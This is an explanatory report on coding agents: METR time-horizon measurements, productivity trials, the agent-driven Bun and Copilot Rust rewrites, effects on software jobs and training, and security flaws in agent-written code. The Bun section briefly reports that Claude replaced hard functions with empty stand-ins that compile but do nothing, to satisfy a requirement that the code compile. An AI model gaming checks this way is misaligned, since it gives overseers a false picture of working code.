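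Those two endpoints alone imply slower growth. Going from 1 hour to 27 in 20 months takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would have reached about 47 hours. METR's trend needn't match this calculation, because METR estimates its trends from a series of models and these two points come from different sets of tasks.

METR had to change the tasks because agents had become too capable for the old ones, which gave unreliable results for time horizons above about 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). There were few very long tasks, and METR had often estimated how long they would take humans instead of measuring it.

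Adding new tasks can change every horizon even when no model has improved. Horizons rise if the new tasks are easier for agents than old tasks that take humans the same time, and fall if they are harder. Running the same models on both sets shows how large the shift is. When METR (2026) made a smaller change to its tasks in January, it recalculated the horizons of 14 models, and most stayed within their earlier margins of error. Changes to the analysis can also shift horizons. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones.

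Outside checks suggest that METR's growth rate is more reliable than its horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to account for uncertainty in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Such an error would not affect the growth rate, because multiplying every horizon by the same number leaves the time between doublings unchanged. However, if METR had given the hardest tasks to its best people, for example, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than measured.

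How much improvement a doubling of the time horizon represents depends on the starting point. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) examined results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for the models than tasks that take 30, but difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. As a result, the time horizon overstates some of the early progress, but not the progress since March 2025, when the horizon was already past half an hour.

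The 27-hour figure excludes Claude Mythos 5.2, which METR (2026) tested before its release and judged substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. METR based this judgment mainly on how well the model sped up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit METR's summary.

### Why agents match skilled people and still fail reviews

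Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks. Yet the best agent on FrontierCode 2.0 scores 45.5%, and the best on Real-SWE fails more than 60% of the time. These results are compatible because the two kinds of test differ in what the agent has to do, how the designers chose the tasks, and whom they compare the agent with.

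Most of METR's tasks are self-contained and define success clearly, whereas a maintainer's request is usually short and leaves out many details, such as which conventions to follow and what must not change. Agents' performance dropped substantially when METR had people judge their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

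This pattern fits how developers train the models, since reinforcement learning works best where a program can score the result. Epoch AI likewise found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that it may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

Grading against many requirements also lowers scores. The typical ExpertCrowd-SWE task has ten requirements. An agent that meets each of ten independent requirements 90% of the time meets all ten about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A reviewer who finds one serious fault will reject the whole change, so an agent that meets most requirements can still fail most reviews.

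The comparison with humans is weaker for the merge-quality tests. METR times people on most of its tasks, whereas the other benchmarks compare agents' work with an expert's finished solution. A skilled contractor given the same 148-word request might also miss unwritten rules. FrontierCode's standard may even be higher than the one projects apply. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, in many cases because Cognition's reviewers found subtle faults in the merged change. Some human-written code that maintainers accepted would presumably fail the benchmark.

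Results from actual workplaces are closer to those of the stricter benchmarks. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, which is research and not mainly programming. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models in the title, which have the highest scores on its general index of AI capability.

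The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons badly overstate what agents can do. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of AI. An extrapolation of METR's trend gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate for September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

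Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's November measurement was 27 hours at 50% success. On the illustrative curve above, the 80% horizon is 5.4 hours, which is still 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

Impossible tasks may explain some of the rest, an objection that Naam discusses. In real work, some requests fail however short they are, because they are contradictory or depend on information that the agent can't get. If 15% of requests are like this, the agent has to succeed on 0.8/0.85, or 94%, of the others to reach 80% overall. On the same curve, that cuts the 80% horizon from 5.4 hours to about 1.1. If a fifth of requests were impossible, even an excellent programmer couldn't reliably reach 80% at any task length. A figure of 12 minutes can therefore mean that the agent is weak, that the work is messy, or both. The companies could narrow this down by publishing how often their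 own engineers fail at the same tasks.

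## What coding agents have done for software output and quality

Benchmarks mostly test agents working alone. In ordinary software work, people direct the agents, review their output and maintain the code afterwards, so a team with a capable agent won't necessarily produce more or better software.

### Trials with and without AI

The best-known experiment on this question is the one Patel raised with Amodei. METR had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers worked on mature projects with which they had an average of five years' experience. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

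Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

The slowdown finding is now dated because it applies to early-2025 tools used by people who already knew their code. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed matters more today, since much of the later evidence on productivity consists of similar self-estimates.

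METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out a slowdown. METR (2026) published these results in February and warned that they were an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI.

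The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, and 30–50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

A made-up example shows how much this can distort the result. A developer has ten tasks. Eight take 100 minutes each by hand and 95 with AI, while the other two take twenty hours each by hand and two with AI. If she submits only the eight, the measured time saving is 5%. Across all ten, it is 69%. But if she would never have done the two long tasks by hand, AI has given her two extra pieces of work rather than saved her time on them, and their value depends on what they were.

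Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also discouraged people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, had trouble reporting how long a task took. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

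### Two large rewrites

Agents now do some work that companies would never have started by hand. Rewriting a large program in another programming language used to be a notoriously bad idea, because it took years and gave users little new. In 2026, two engineers published detailed accounts of doing it with agents.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the faster of the two. Bun runs JavaScript, the main language of the web, outside a browser, and Claude Code depends on it. Jarred Sumner originally wrote Bun in Zig, which requires programmers to release memory by hand. Programmers sometimes released memory twice, which caused crashes, or not at all, which caused leaks. Rust prevents many of these mistakes. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used an unreleased Anthropic model for much of the rewrite.

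Stephen Toub, an engineer at GitHub's owner, Microsoft, wrote the other account. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) explains how GitHub moved the harness behind its Copilot agent to Rust.

| | Bun | Copilot's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Original language | Zig | TypeScript |
| Size | 535,496 lines of old code | more than 800,000 lines of new code |
| Time | 11 days to merge, then 14 weeks to release | about 14.5 weeks, with releases throughout |
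| People | one engineer supervising | one engineer leading, with teammates reviewing and connecting it to other software |
| Cost of model use | about $165,000 | about $120,000 |
| Engineer's estimate without agents | three engineers for a year | a whole team for a year or two |

Sumner spent about three hours working out a guide with Claude for translating each Zig pattern into Rust, then tried it on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece, two more looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing copies saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning.

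None of the first draft worked. Sumner had the agents work through about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Along the way, when the instructions asked for code that compiled, Claude began replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, which compile but do nothing. This stopped within hours of Sumner changing the reviewers' instructions.

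GitHub's engineers worked more gradually. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that they replaced one component per pull request and shipped 135 releases during the rewrite. Toub estimated that he spent roughly three weeks of his own time, in addition to the cost of the models. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) counts 128 pull requests, an average of more than 6,000 lines of new code each. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that no human read all 800,000 lines. In GitHub's own benchmarks, the new harness ran three to six times as fast when used as a separate program.

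### Why translation suits agents

In a rewrite, the old program defines what the new one should do. If the old program also has thorough tests, an agent can check its work thousands of times without asking anyone. Bun's suite has about 60,000 tests, which make nearly 1.4 million checks on one version of Linux. The tests are written in TypeScript, so Sumner could run them on both the Zig and Rust versions. GitHub likewise ran its existing end-to-end tests against each replacement part.

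Speed also avoids a problem that delays manual rewrites. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that colleagues keep adding features to the old program during a rewrite. The new program then needs those features too, so a nine-month estimate can turn into two years. An 11-day rewrite leaves little time for the old program to change.

Agents are most likely to miss behaviour that users rely on but nobody wrote down or tested. Sumner reports 19 known regressions, where the rewrite broke something that had worked. In one, a line looked the same in both languages, but Rust omits that kind of line from finished releases, so a necessary step inside it no longer ran. The team has fixed them all. A faithful translation also keeps old faults. If an agent had translated the library's website into Rust before anyone complained, it would probably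 have reproduced both the late-fine bug and the odd workaround in the reminder emails.

Neither case shows that agents can produce a new product at the same speed, because nobody had to decide what the program should do. Both engineers were also unusually skilled, both projects had good tests, and both companies sell coding agents. Companies rarely publish accounts of rewrites they abandoned, so two successes are weak evidence of how often rewrites succeed.

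The amount of labour saved is also uncertain. In 2021, the software company Sentry converted 95,000 lines from one language to a closely related one. The Pragmatic Engineer's *We need to talk about migrations with AI* says this took around ten engineers a year and a half. If they had worked on nothing else, they would have converted about 6,300 lines per engineer per year. At that pace, Bun would have taken 85 engineer-years rather than the three Sumner estimated. Sentry's engineers surely had other duties, but the gap shows that estimates of how long such work would have taken by hand are unreliable.

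Sumner's $165,000 covers only the models' work before the merge. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, points out that the figure seems to leave out the computers that ran the tests, and that Anthropic's staff and agents kept working on the code for months after the merge. The release slipped repeatedly. In June, Sumner promised it for 7 July (Piirainen, *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*), but it came out on 20 August (Bun, 2026).

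But the software does work. Claude Code had been running on the Rust version since June, which Willison confirmed by inspecting his own copy. In October, Allam (2026) announced in *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* that Trigger.dev, a company outside Anthropic, had adopted the new version for its customers' programs.

### Use and delivery across the industry

Few independent figures show how much code comes from agents. In February 2026, METR put Claude Code's share of GitHub commits (saved changes to a repository) at about 4%. That figure excludes commits by other agents and agent-written code that people submit under their own names.

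The share is much higher in projects whose owners build agents, as with Claude Tag at Anthropic. In August, Piirainen counted 15,800 commits by Bun's bot in a month and 790 by Sumner. Neither case is strong evidence about ordinary companies.

Developers use agents far more often than they fully delegate work to them. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in late 2025, and according to O'Reilly, a technical publisher, they reported a 50% gain in productivity. Yet most said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the share is probably higher now.

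DORA, a Google research programme that surveys thousands of software professionals a year, found in 2025 that greater use of AI was associated with faster but less stable software delivery. Google sells AI tools, and the finding on stability does not favour them. The survey shows a correlation, so it can't establish that AI caused either effect.

Vendors have more detailed records, but also more reason to present them selectively. In a 2025 report on more than 10,000 developers, Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, found that developers on teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests. However, reviews took 91% longer, and Faros found no clear improvement for companies as a whole. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, found 1.7 times as many problems in AI-written code as in human-written code, according to vibecodehq.pages.dev. CodeRabbit profits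 if customers worry about such problems, and the count also depends on how serious a fault must be to be included.

### The bottleneck moves to review

Faros's results are what one would expect from Amdahl's law. Suppose a change to the library's website takes ten working days from request to release. The engineer spends four of them (40%) writing code. The other six go to deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and releasing. If an agent makes the writing five times as fast, it takes 0.8 days. The whole change then takes 6.8 days, so the process is about 1.5 times as fast (10/6.8).

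The gain shrinks further if the agent's code is harder to review. If review used to take two of the ten days and now takes twice as long, the total is 8.8 days, only about 1.14 times as fast as before. This can easily happen because people who write code themselves understand most of it by the time they finish, while reviewers of an agent's code have to build that understanding from nothing.

Teams can also start more changes than they can finish. On 9 July, Bun's bot had 1,277 open pull requests, and 18 days later it had 2,475, an increase of about 67 a day. Lockwood estimated that running the checks and merging them all one after another would take 86 days, or about 29 a day, so the queue was growing more than twice as fast as that process could have emptied it. Checks can run in parallel, and the team may never have meant to merge many of these changes, but someone or something still has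 to decide which ones are worth merging.

The obvious response is to have agents review the code too. In Bun's rewrite, reviewing agents caught bugs in code that had compiled without errors, including one that would have released the same memory twice. Sumner read much of the code himself, but spent a good part of his effort checking whether the reviewers were finding real differences between the old and new versions. Splitting effort this way is reasonable when a million automated checks also test the code. It is much riskier when the same model wrote both a new feature and its six tests, since it may have misunderstood the request in both.

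### Code that has to keep changing

Software that works today can still be hard to change next year. Suppose the library starts lending DVDs, with a late fine of 50p a day. An agent copies the function that calculates book fines and changes the rate. It does the same for magazines and then for laptops, and the tests pass each time. When the library later stops charging fines for days it is closed, someone has to change four functions and may miss one. A reviewer who saw only one of the agent's changes might have found nothing wrong.

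Most benchmarks miss this because they end after one change. SlopCodeBench, from early 2026, has an agent repeatedly extend its own program as the requirements change. Over successive rounds, the agents' code usually became more repetitive, and more of its complexity ended up in a few large functions. Human-written projects tracked over time showed no such decline. Instructions to write cleaner code made the initial code better but didn't stop the deterioration. The models were older than today's, and nobody cleaned up the code between rounds, which a good engineer would do.

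Researchers at Singapore Management University also warned in April that AI-generated code was adding long-term maintenance costs to real projects.

Yet people let code decay too, usually because tidying it takes time they would rather spend on something else, and agents make that work much faster. Engineer's Codex argues that small repairs are now worth doing because an engineer can finish ten or twenty in the week that one used to take. Downie had Copilot add many tests to the blogging program he maintains before he upgraded it.

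Bun provides the most detailed evidence for this reply. A program that used Bun to package the same project 2,000 times ended up holding about 6.7 gigabytes of memory with the last Zig version, but levelled off at about 0.6 gigabytes with the Rust version. After the merge, the team set up a program that runs around the clock, feeding unusual input to Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files. It sends any failure to Claude, which reproduces the bug and proposes a fix for a person to review. By July it had run the parsers 100 billion times and produced around 15 pull requests.

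Only part of that improvement is due to agents. Rust prevents many memory leaks, and Bun's old code may have been unusually poor. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, writes in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that Zig's developers had become "increasingly horrified" when they read it. He has an interest in defending Zig, but if he is right, a careful clean-up in that language would also have removed many of the bugs.

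### The cost to volunteer maintainers

Much of the world's software depends on open-source projects that volunteers maintain in their spare time. These projects accept changes and bug reports from strangers, and the effort of writing one used to discourage people who weren't serious. Agents have removed most of that effort, but maintainers still have to assess each submission. If each one takes half an hour to assess and one in ten is useful, a maintainer spends five hours for every useful submission.

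Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws in January 2026. People had been sending in AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist, and each took time to disprove. But a few months earlier, Stenberg had praised a long list of real bugs that a researcher had found in curl with AI tools and checked before sending.

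Maintainers can ask contributors to do the same, or have an agent screen submissions before a person reads them. But the agent will sometimes reject good submissions, and newcomers, whom these projects need as future maintainers, are the least able to contest a rejection. Bun can pay engineers to review thousands of proposed changes, while a volunteer with the same queue may stop accepting work from strangers.

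## Effects on the jobs and skills of software engineers

Coding agents haven't caused mass job losses among software engineers so far. The number of developers in the United States was still growing in early 2026, though more slowly than before 2022. But employers are hiring fewer young people for jobs that AI can partly do, and economists disagree about how much of this decline AI has caused.

### From lines of code to jobs

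In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. In his interview with Patel, he said this was "worlds apart" from claiming that companies would need 90% fewer engineers, which is how many people had understood it. He described several stages between the two. AI first writes 90% of the lines of code, and then all of them. Next it does 90% of engineers' tasks from start to finish, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos, and then all of today's tasks. Finally, demand for engineers falls by 90%. Amodei expects this last stage to happen too, but none of the stages guarantees the next.

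When AI writes 90% of the lines, the remaining 10% may be the hardest, and whoever writes them has to understand the AI's code too. Even if an agent writes every line, people still have other work to do. The engineer at the library, for example, might still spend most of the day finding out which days count as late and checking the repair before release.

An agent that can do 90% of an engineer's tasks is also very different from one that can do all of them. If those tasks take up 90% of the engineer's time and the agent does them instantly, then by Amdahl's law the engineer can produce at most ten times as much. This limit remains until the agent can do the other tenth as well, because every project still has to wait for a person.

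Even then, engineers might move on to other work. Amodei suggests they could manage agents and take on higher-level tasks that aren't part of the job today. The job has changed in this way before. The number of people employed as "computer programmers" has been shrinking for decades, while the number of software developers has grown. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) reject the idea that AI will replace the profession in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*.

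### How demand can offset saved labour

If agents make software cheaper, customers may buy more of it. The price elasticity of demand, *e*, measures how strongly they respond. When *e* is 1.5, a 1% price cut raises the quantity they want by about 1.5%.

If each engineer produces *g* times as much as before, and the price of software falls to 1/*g* of its old level, customers want *g*^*e* times as much software. Each unit takes 1/*g* as much labour, so the total labour needed is multiplied by *g*^*e*/*g*, or *g*^(*e* − 1).

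| Elasticity *e* | Labour needed if output per engineer doubles | Labour needed if it rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 times | 0.10 times |
| 0.5 | 0.71 times | 0.32 times |
| 1 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 1.41 times | 3.16 times |

A tenfold rise in output per engineer cuts the need for engineers by 90% only if customers buy no extra software. If the elasticity of demand for software is 0.5, engineers would have to become a hundred times as productive for the same cut.

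The formula assumes that engineers' pay is the whole cost of software, that the AI is free, and that companies pass on all of the saving. It also holds constant pay and everything else that affects demand. If engineers' pay instead makes up half the price, doubling their output cuts the price by 25%, not 50%. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers then want about 1.54 times as much software, which takes 0.77 times as much labour, so employment falls by 23% even though demand is elastic.

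The formula also assumes that engineers will do the extra work. If agents can do all of it, or if accountants and lawyers use agents to write their own programs, software output could grow enormously without creating jobs for engineers.

So far, software output has grown faster than output per developer, so employment has kept rising. *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) finds that inflation-adjusted US software output per developer grew by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025, up from 3.9% a year between 2003 and 2022. But total output grew by about 9.3% a year. By February 2026 there were 2.5 million developers, over 400,000 more than when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

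These figures don't measure the elasticity, because demand for software may have grown for reasons other than price. That demand could also stop growing. Machines made cloth much cheaper during the 19th century, and textile employment rose for decades because people bought so much more cloth. By the mid-20th century, as Bessen puts it, closets were full, and further price cuts no longer created many jobs.

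### Fewer jobs for young workers

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used data from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month. The researchers first published the study in August 2025 and a year later extended the data to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models, then compared employment by age. Software development and customer service are among the most susceptible occupations.

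Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Their employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%.

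The 19% figure covers many occupations, not just software engineering, and the results barely change when the researchers leave out computer jobs. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) puts the fall in employment among young software developers at about 20%, but this is an actual drop rather than a shortfall relative to other young workers.

Employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI has fallen mainly because employers hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more. The rate at which young workers left these jobs fell after 2022, but hiring fell further. The type of AI use also seems to matter. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people mainly use Claude to do tasks for them, and showed no such pattern where people mainly use it to help with their own work.

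*AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a study by two Federal Reserve economists, uses a monthly household survey to track employment among programmers of all ages. About 5.7 million people work in jobs that involve a lot of programming. Their number grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT and by about 1% a year afterwards.

Some of that slowdown might have come from trouble in the industries that employ programmers, so Crane and Soto calculated how many programmers there would have been if each industry had kept the same share of them in its workforce. Compared with that estimate, growth was still about three percentage points a year slower after ChatGPT's release, which adds up to roughly 500,000 jobs over three years. The economists don't conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs, since many would-be programmers found other work. The result is also somewhat sensitive to how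 a programming job is defined. When they made their definition about 25% broader or narrower, about half of the estimates lost statistical significance.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

The main objection to blaming AI is that the decline began too early. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026), a paper for the US think tank Economic Innovation Group, points out that employment of young workers in exposed jobs turned down immediately after ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have reorganized their work around AI. US interest rates had started rising in March 2022, eight months before the release. Higher rates make investing in growth more expensive, and new recruits are easier to cut than existing staff.

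Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether interest rates explained the gap between the most and least exposed occupations by controlling for how sensitive each occupation had been to rates in the past. Their estimate of the gap changed only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. But their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect on office work. A better argument against the interest-rate explanation is that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

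Companies also hired too many people during the pandemic. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, but over-hiring alone can't easily explain the other 17, which took relative employment well below its earlier level.

Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Exposed jobs tend to employ graduates, and the gap shrinks from about 18 points to 9 when the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of graduates. Something unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, may have hurt graduates. But AI may be best at the textbook knowledge that graduates have just acquired, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate.

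A change in tax law is another possible cause. From 2022, US companies had to spread the tax deduction for software development over several years, which made developers more expensive to employ. Crane and Soto found a similar slowdown in industries with few programmers, where the change should have mattered less.

The payroll data may also overstate the gap nationally. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in a large census survey, too small to distinguish from zero. But in the industries most relevant to software (professional, information and financial services), the two sources agree closely, at 23 and 21 points.

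*What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, concludes that other causes probably explain much of the decline around 2022, when AI could do little, but that a direct effect of AI became more plausible from 2024. Crane and Soto's data fit this timing, because the shortfall of programmers widened noticeably only in mid-2024. Companies may also have slowed hiring before AI saved them any work, because they expected it to improve.

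SIEPR also advises scepticism when companies blame AI for layoffs, since some want to free up money for AI investment or undo earlier over-hiring. The wider economy shows no sign of mass unemployment. US unemployment was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

### More job adverts, but fewer hires

Job postings for software developers have partly recovered since coding agents became popular. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that US software postings rose by almost 15% between Claude Code's launch in February 2025 and mid-2026, while postings for all jobs fell by 7%. Software postings started from a low point, however, and were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in the year to May 2026, so the recovery has helped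 beginners little.

More recent figures are weaker. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reports that engineering openings at technology companies worldwide grew by 2.5% in the year to November, after 15% in 2025 and 29% in 2024. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, less than half the 239,000 hired in the peak year of 2022.

Since January 2024, openings have risen by 44% while hires have fallen by 17%. Rachitsky attributes this to good engineers becoming harder to recruit. Alternatively, employers may be posting more adverts they don't seriously intend to fill, since AI makes them easy to write.

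Hiring can halve without employment falling if fewer people leave their jobs. In the payroll data, both hiring and departures have declined since 2022 across all age groups. Such a market is harder on new graduates, who need a first job, than on experienced engineers, who can stay in their current jobs until hiring recovers.

Openings for product managers, who decide what a program should do, have grown by 56% since the start of 2023, compared with 43% for engineers. One would expect this if agents make code cheaper to produce and leave people to decide what is worth building, but the figures don't establish that agents are the cause.

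### Who can direct an agent well

Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions suggests that subject knowledge matters more than programming skill. A language model read each session and rated the user's expertise at that task. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they know exactly which rules a bookkeeping program must follow and notice when it gets one wrong.

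The study counted a session as a verified success if the user seemed to have achieved their goal and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novices met this standard in 15% of sessions, while users at intermediate level or above did so in 28–33%. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5–7% of other users. The agent also did more with each instruction from an expert, typically taking 12 actions, compared with five for a novice.

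Occupation made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. Managers did slightly better than engineers, perhaps because they are used to delegating, or because they more often tell the agent that it has done what they wanted, which the study counts as evidence of success.

The model rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session that went badly for other reasons could make the user look like a novice. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone used the code afterwards. A librarian who knows the lending rules could probably get an agent to correct the late fines, but might not think to ask what else depends on the count of late days. That kind of mistake may go unnoticed until long after the session ends.

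### Learning to program when an agent can do the exercises

If directing agents well depends on understanding the problem, beginners need a way to acquire that understanding, and using AI can get in the way. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a 2026 paper on how to measure learning, notes that experiments repeatedly find that AI help improves people's immediate performance but leaves their later unaided ability unchanged or lower. The results vary a great deal with how the interaction with the AI is designed. Companies' usage records can't settle the question because they show what people produce with AI, not what they learn.

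*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes one such experiment. Participants solved logic puzzles without help, then with AI available on request, and then without it again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the final round, and people asked more often when help cost them less. Participants chose whether to ask, so those who struggled may have asked more. A short session of puzzles is also very different from years of engineering. Still, the result fits the idea that people learn less when AI does the reasoning for them.

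Programmers who use AI alongside practice can also be hard to distinguish from those who use it instead of practice. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025, and compared their practice records with the lists of contestants at two major international contests. Codeforces doesn't stop people from using AI, but the contests ban it and supervise entrants in person. The patterns suggest that the contests' qualifying rounds admit people who use AI alongside practice and exclude those who use it instead. An employer who looks only at work that applicants did with AI may not be able to tell the two groups apart.

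At work, beginners used to learn from small jobs that a colleague could easily check. A new engineer might have taken a day to fix the late-fine bug, for example, and learned that the reminder emails depended on the same count. An agent now fixes the bug in minutes, and the new engineer learns nothing from it.

Coding agents can also make it more expensive to train beginners. Suppose a beginner earns £40,000 a year and does simple repairs worth £30,000 while learning. The employer is in effect paying £10,000 for training. If an agent can do the same repairs for £2,000, the cost of training rises to £38,000. Once trained, the engineer may leave for a competitor, so each company has reason to wait for others to do the training. If they all wait, there will eventually be too few experienced engineers to supervise the agents.

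Optimists expect new kinds of entry-level work to replace the old. Earlier technologies created many jobs that nobody had foreseen, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their measures, which cover existing tasks, would only partly capture new ones. AI could also make beginners useful sooner. In one experiment that SIEPR describes, an early version of GitHub Copilot helped less experienced programmers most. Anthropic similarly found that intermediate users did nearly as well as experts. A graduate might start by testing agents' work, or by building small tools for a department that could not afford an engineer.

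So far there is little evidence that many such jobs exist. The gap for young workers was still widening in June 2026, and most of the growth in software job adverts was for senior staff. New jobs would also have to teach judgment, which beginners may not learn by approving an agent's changes all day. Employers could ask them to attempt a fix before seeing the agent's version, or to explain the agent's change to a senior colleague, though both would reduce the time the agent saves.

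## Security flaws in the code that agents write

A reviewer who approves an agent's changes all day may approve insecure ones too, because code can work as intended and still contain a vulnerability. Suppose the library wants a page where borrowers can see their loans. The page's web address ends with a membership number, and the agent writes code that displays the record for that number. The tests confirm that member 4127 sees the right books after logging in, and that someone who hasn't logged in sees nothing. But the code never checks that the number belongs to the person logged in, so member 4127 can change one digit in the address and see another member's loans and home address.

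Ordinary tests mostly check that permitted actions succeed and rarely check that forbidden ones fail. An engineer can list what a page should do, but the list of things it should block is much longer and rarely appears in the request. Users complain when a feature doesn't work, but a missing security check causes no trouble until someone abuses it. Training has the same gap if an environment's hidden tests check only that the feature works.

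### Veracode's results

Veracode, a company that sells security testing, had evaluated more than 150 models by spring 2026. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four types of flaw. In each task, the model completes a function from a comment that describes what the function should do. The function can be written in a safe or an unsafe way, and the prompt doesn't mention security. Veracode's own scanner then checks the code for the flaw without running it.

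In October 2026 the average model passed 62% of the tasks, which Veracode (2026) called the first meaningful gain since 2025. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared first place at 73%. That is one point above the 72% that Veracode (2025) reported for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier, although the company presented it as a record, five points above the previous high.

*AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) compares the pass rates for each type of flaw with those from July, when the overall average was 56%.

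| Flaw | What goes wrong | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | The program protects data with a method that others can break | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | The database treats a user's text as a command | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | Visitors' browsers run text from another user as code | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | A user's text reaches the program's log unfiltered, so the user can forge entries | 12% | 12.6% |

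The four October figures average 50.4%, and Vonk couldn't reconcile them with the 62% headline figure. Weighting the four flaws differently might explain the gap, but Veracode's published design gives each flaw the same number of tasks. The July figures average 49.3%, so by this measure the improvement was about one point instead of six. Veracode also tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, and the average may have risen partly because the added models were stronger.

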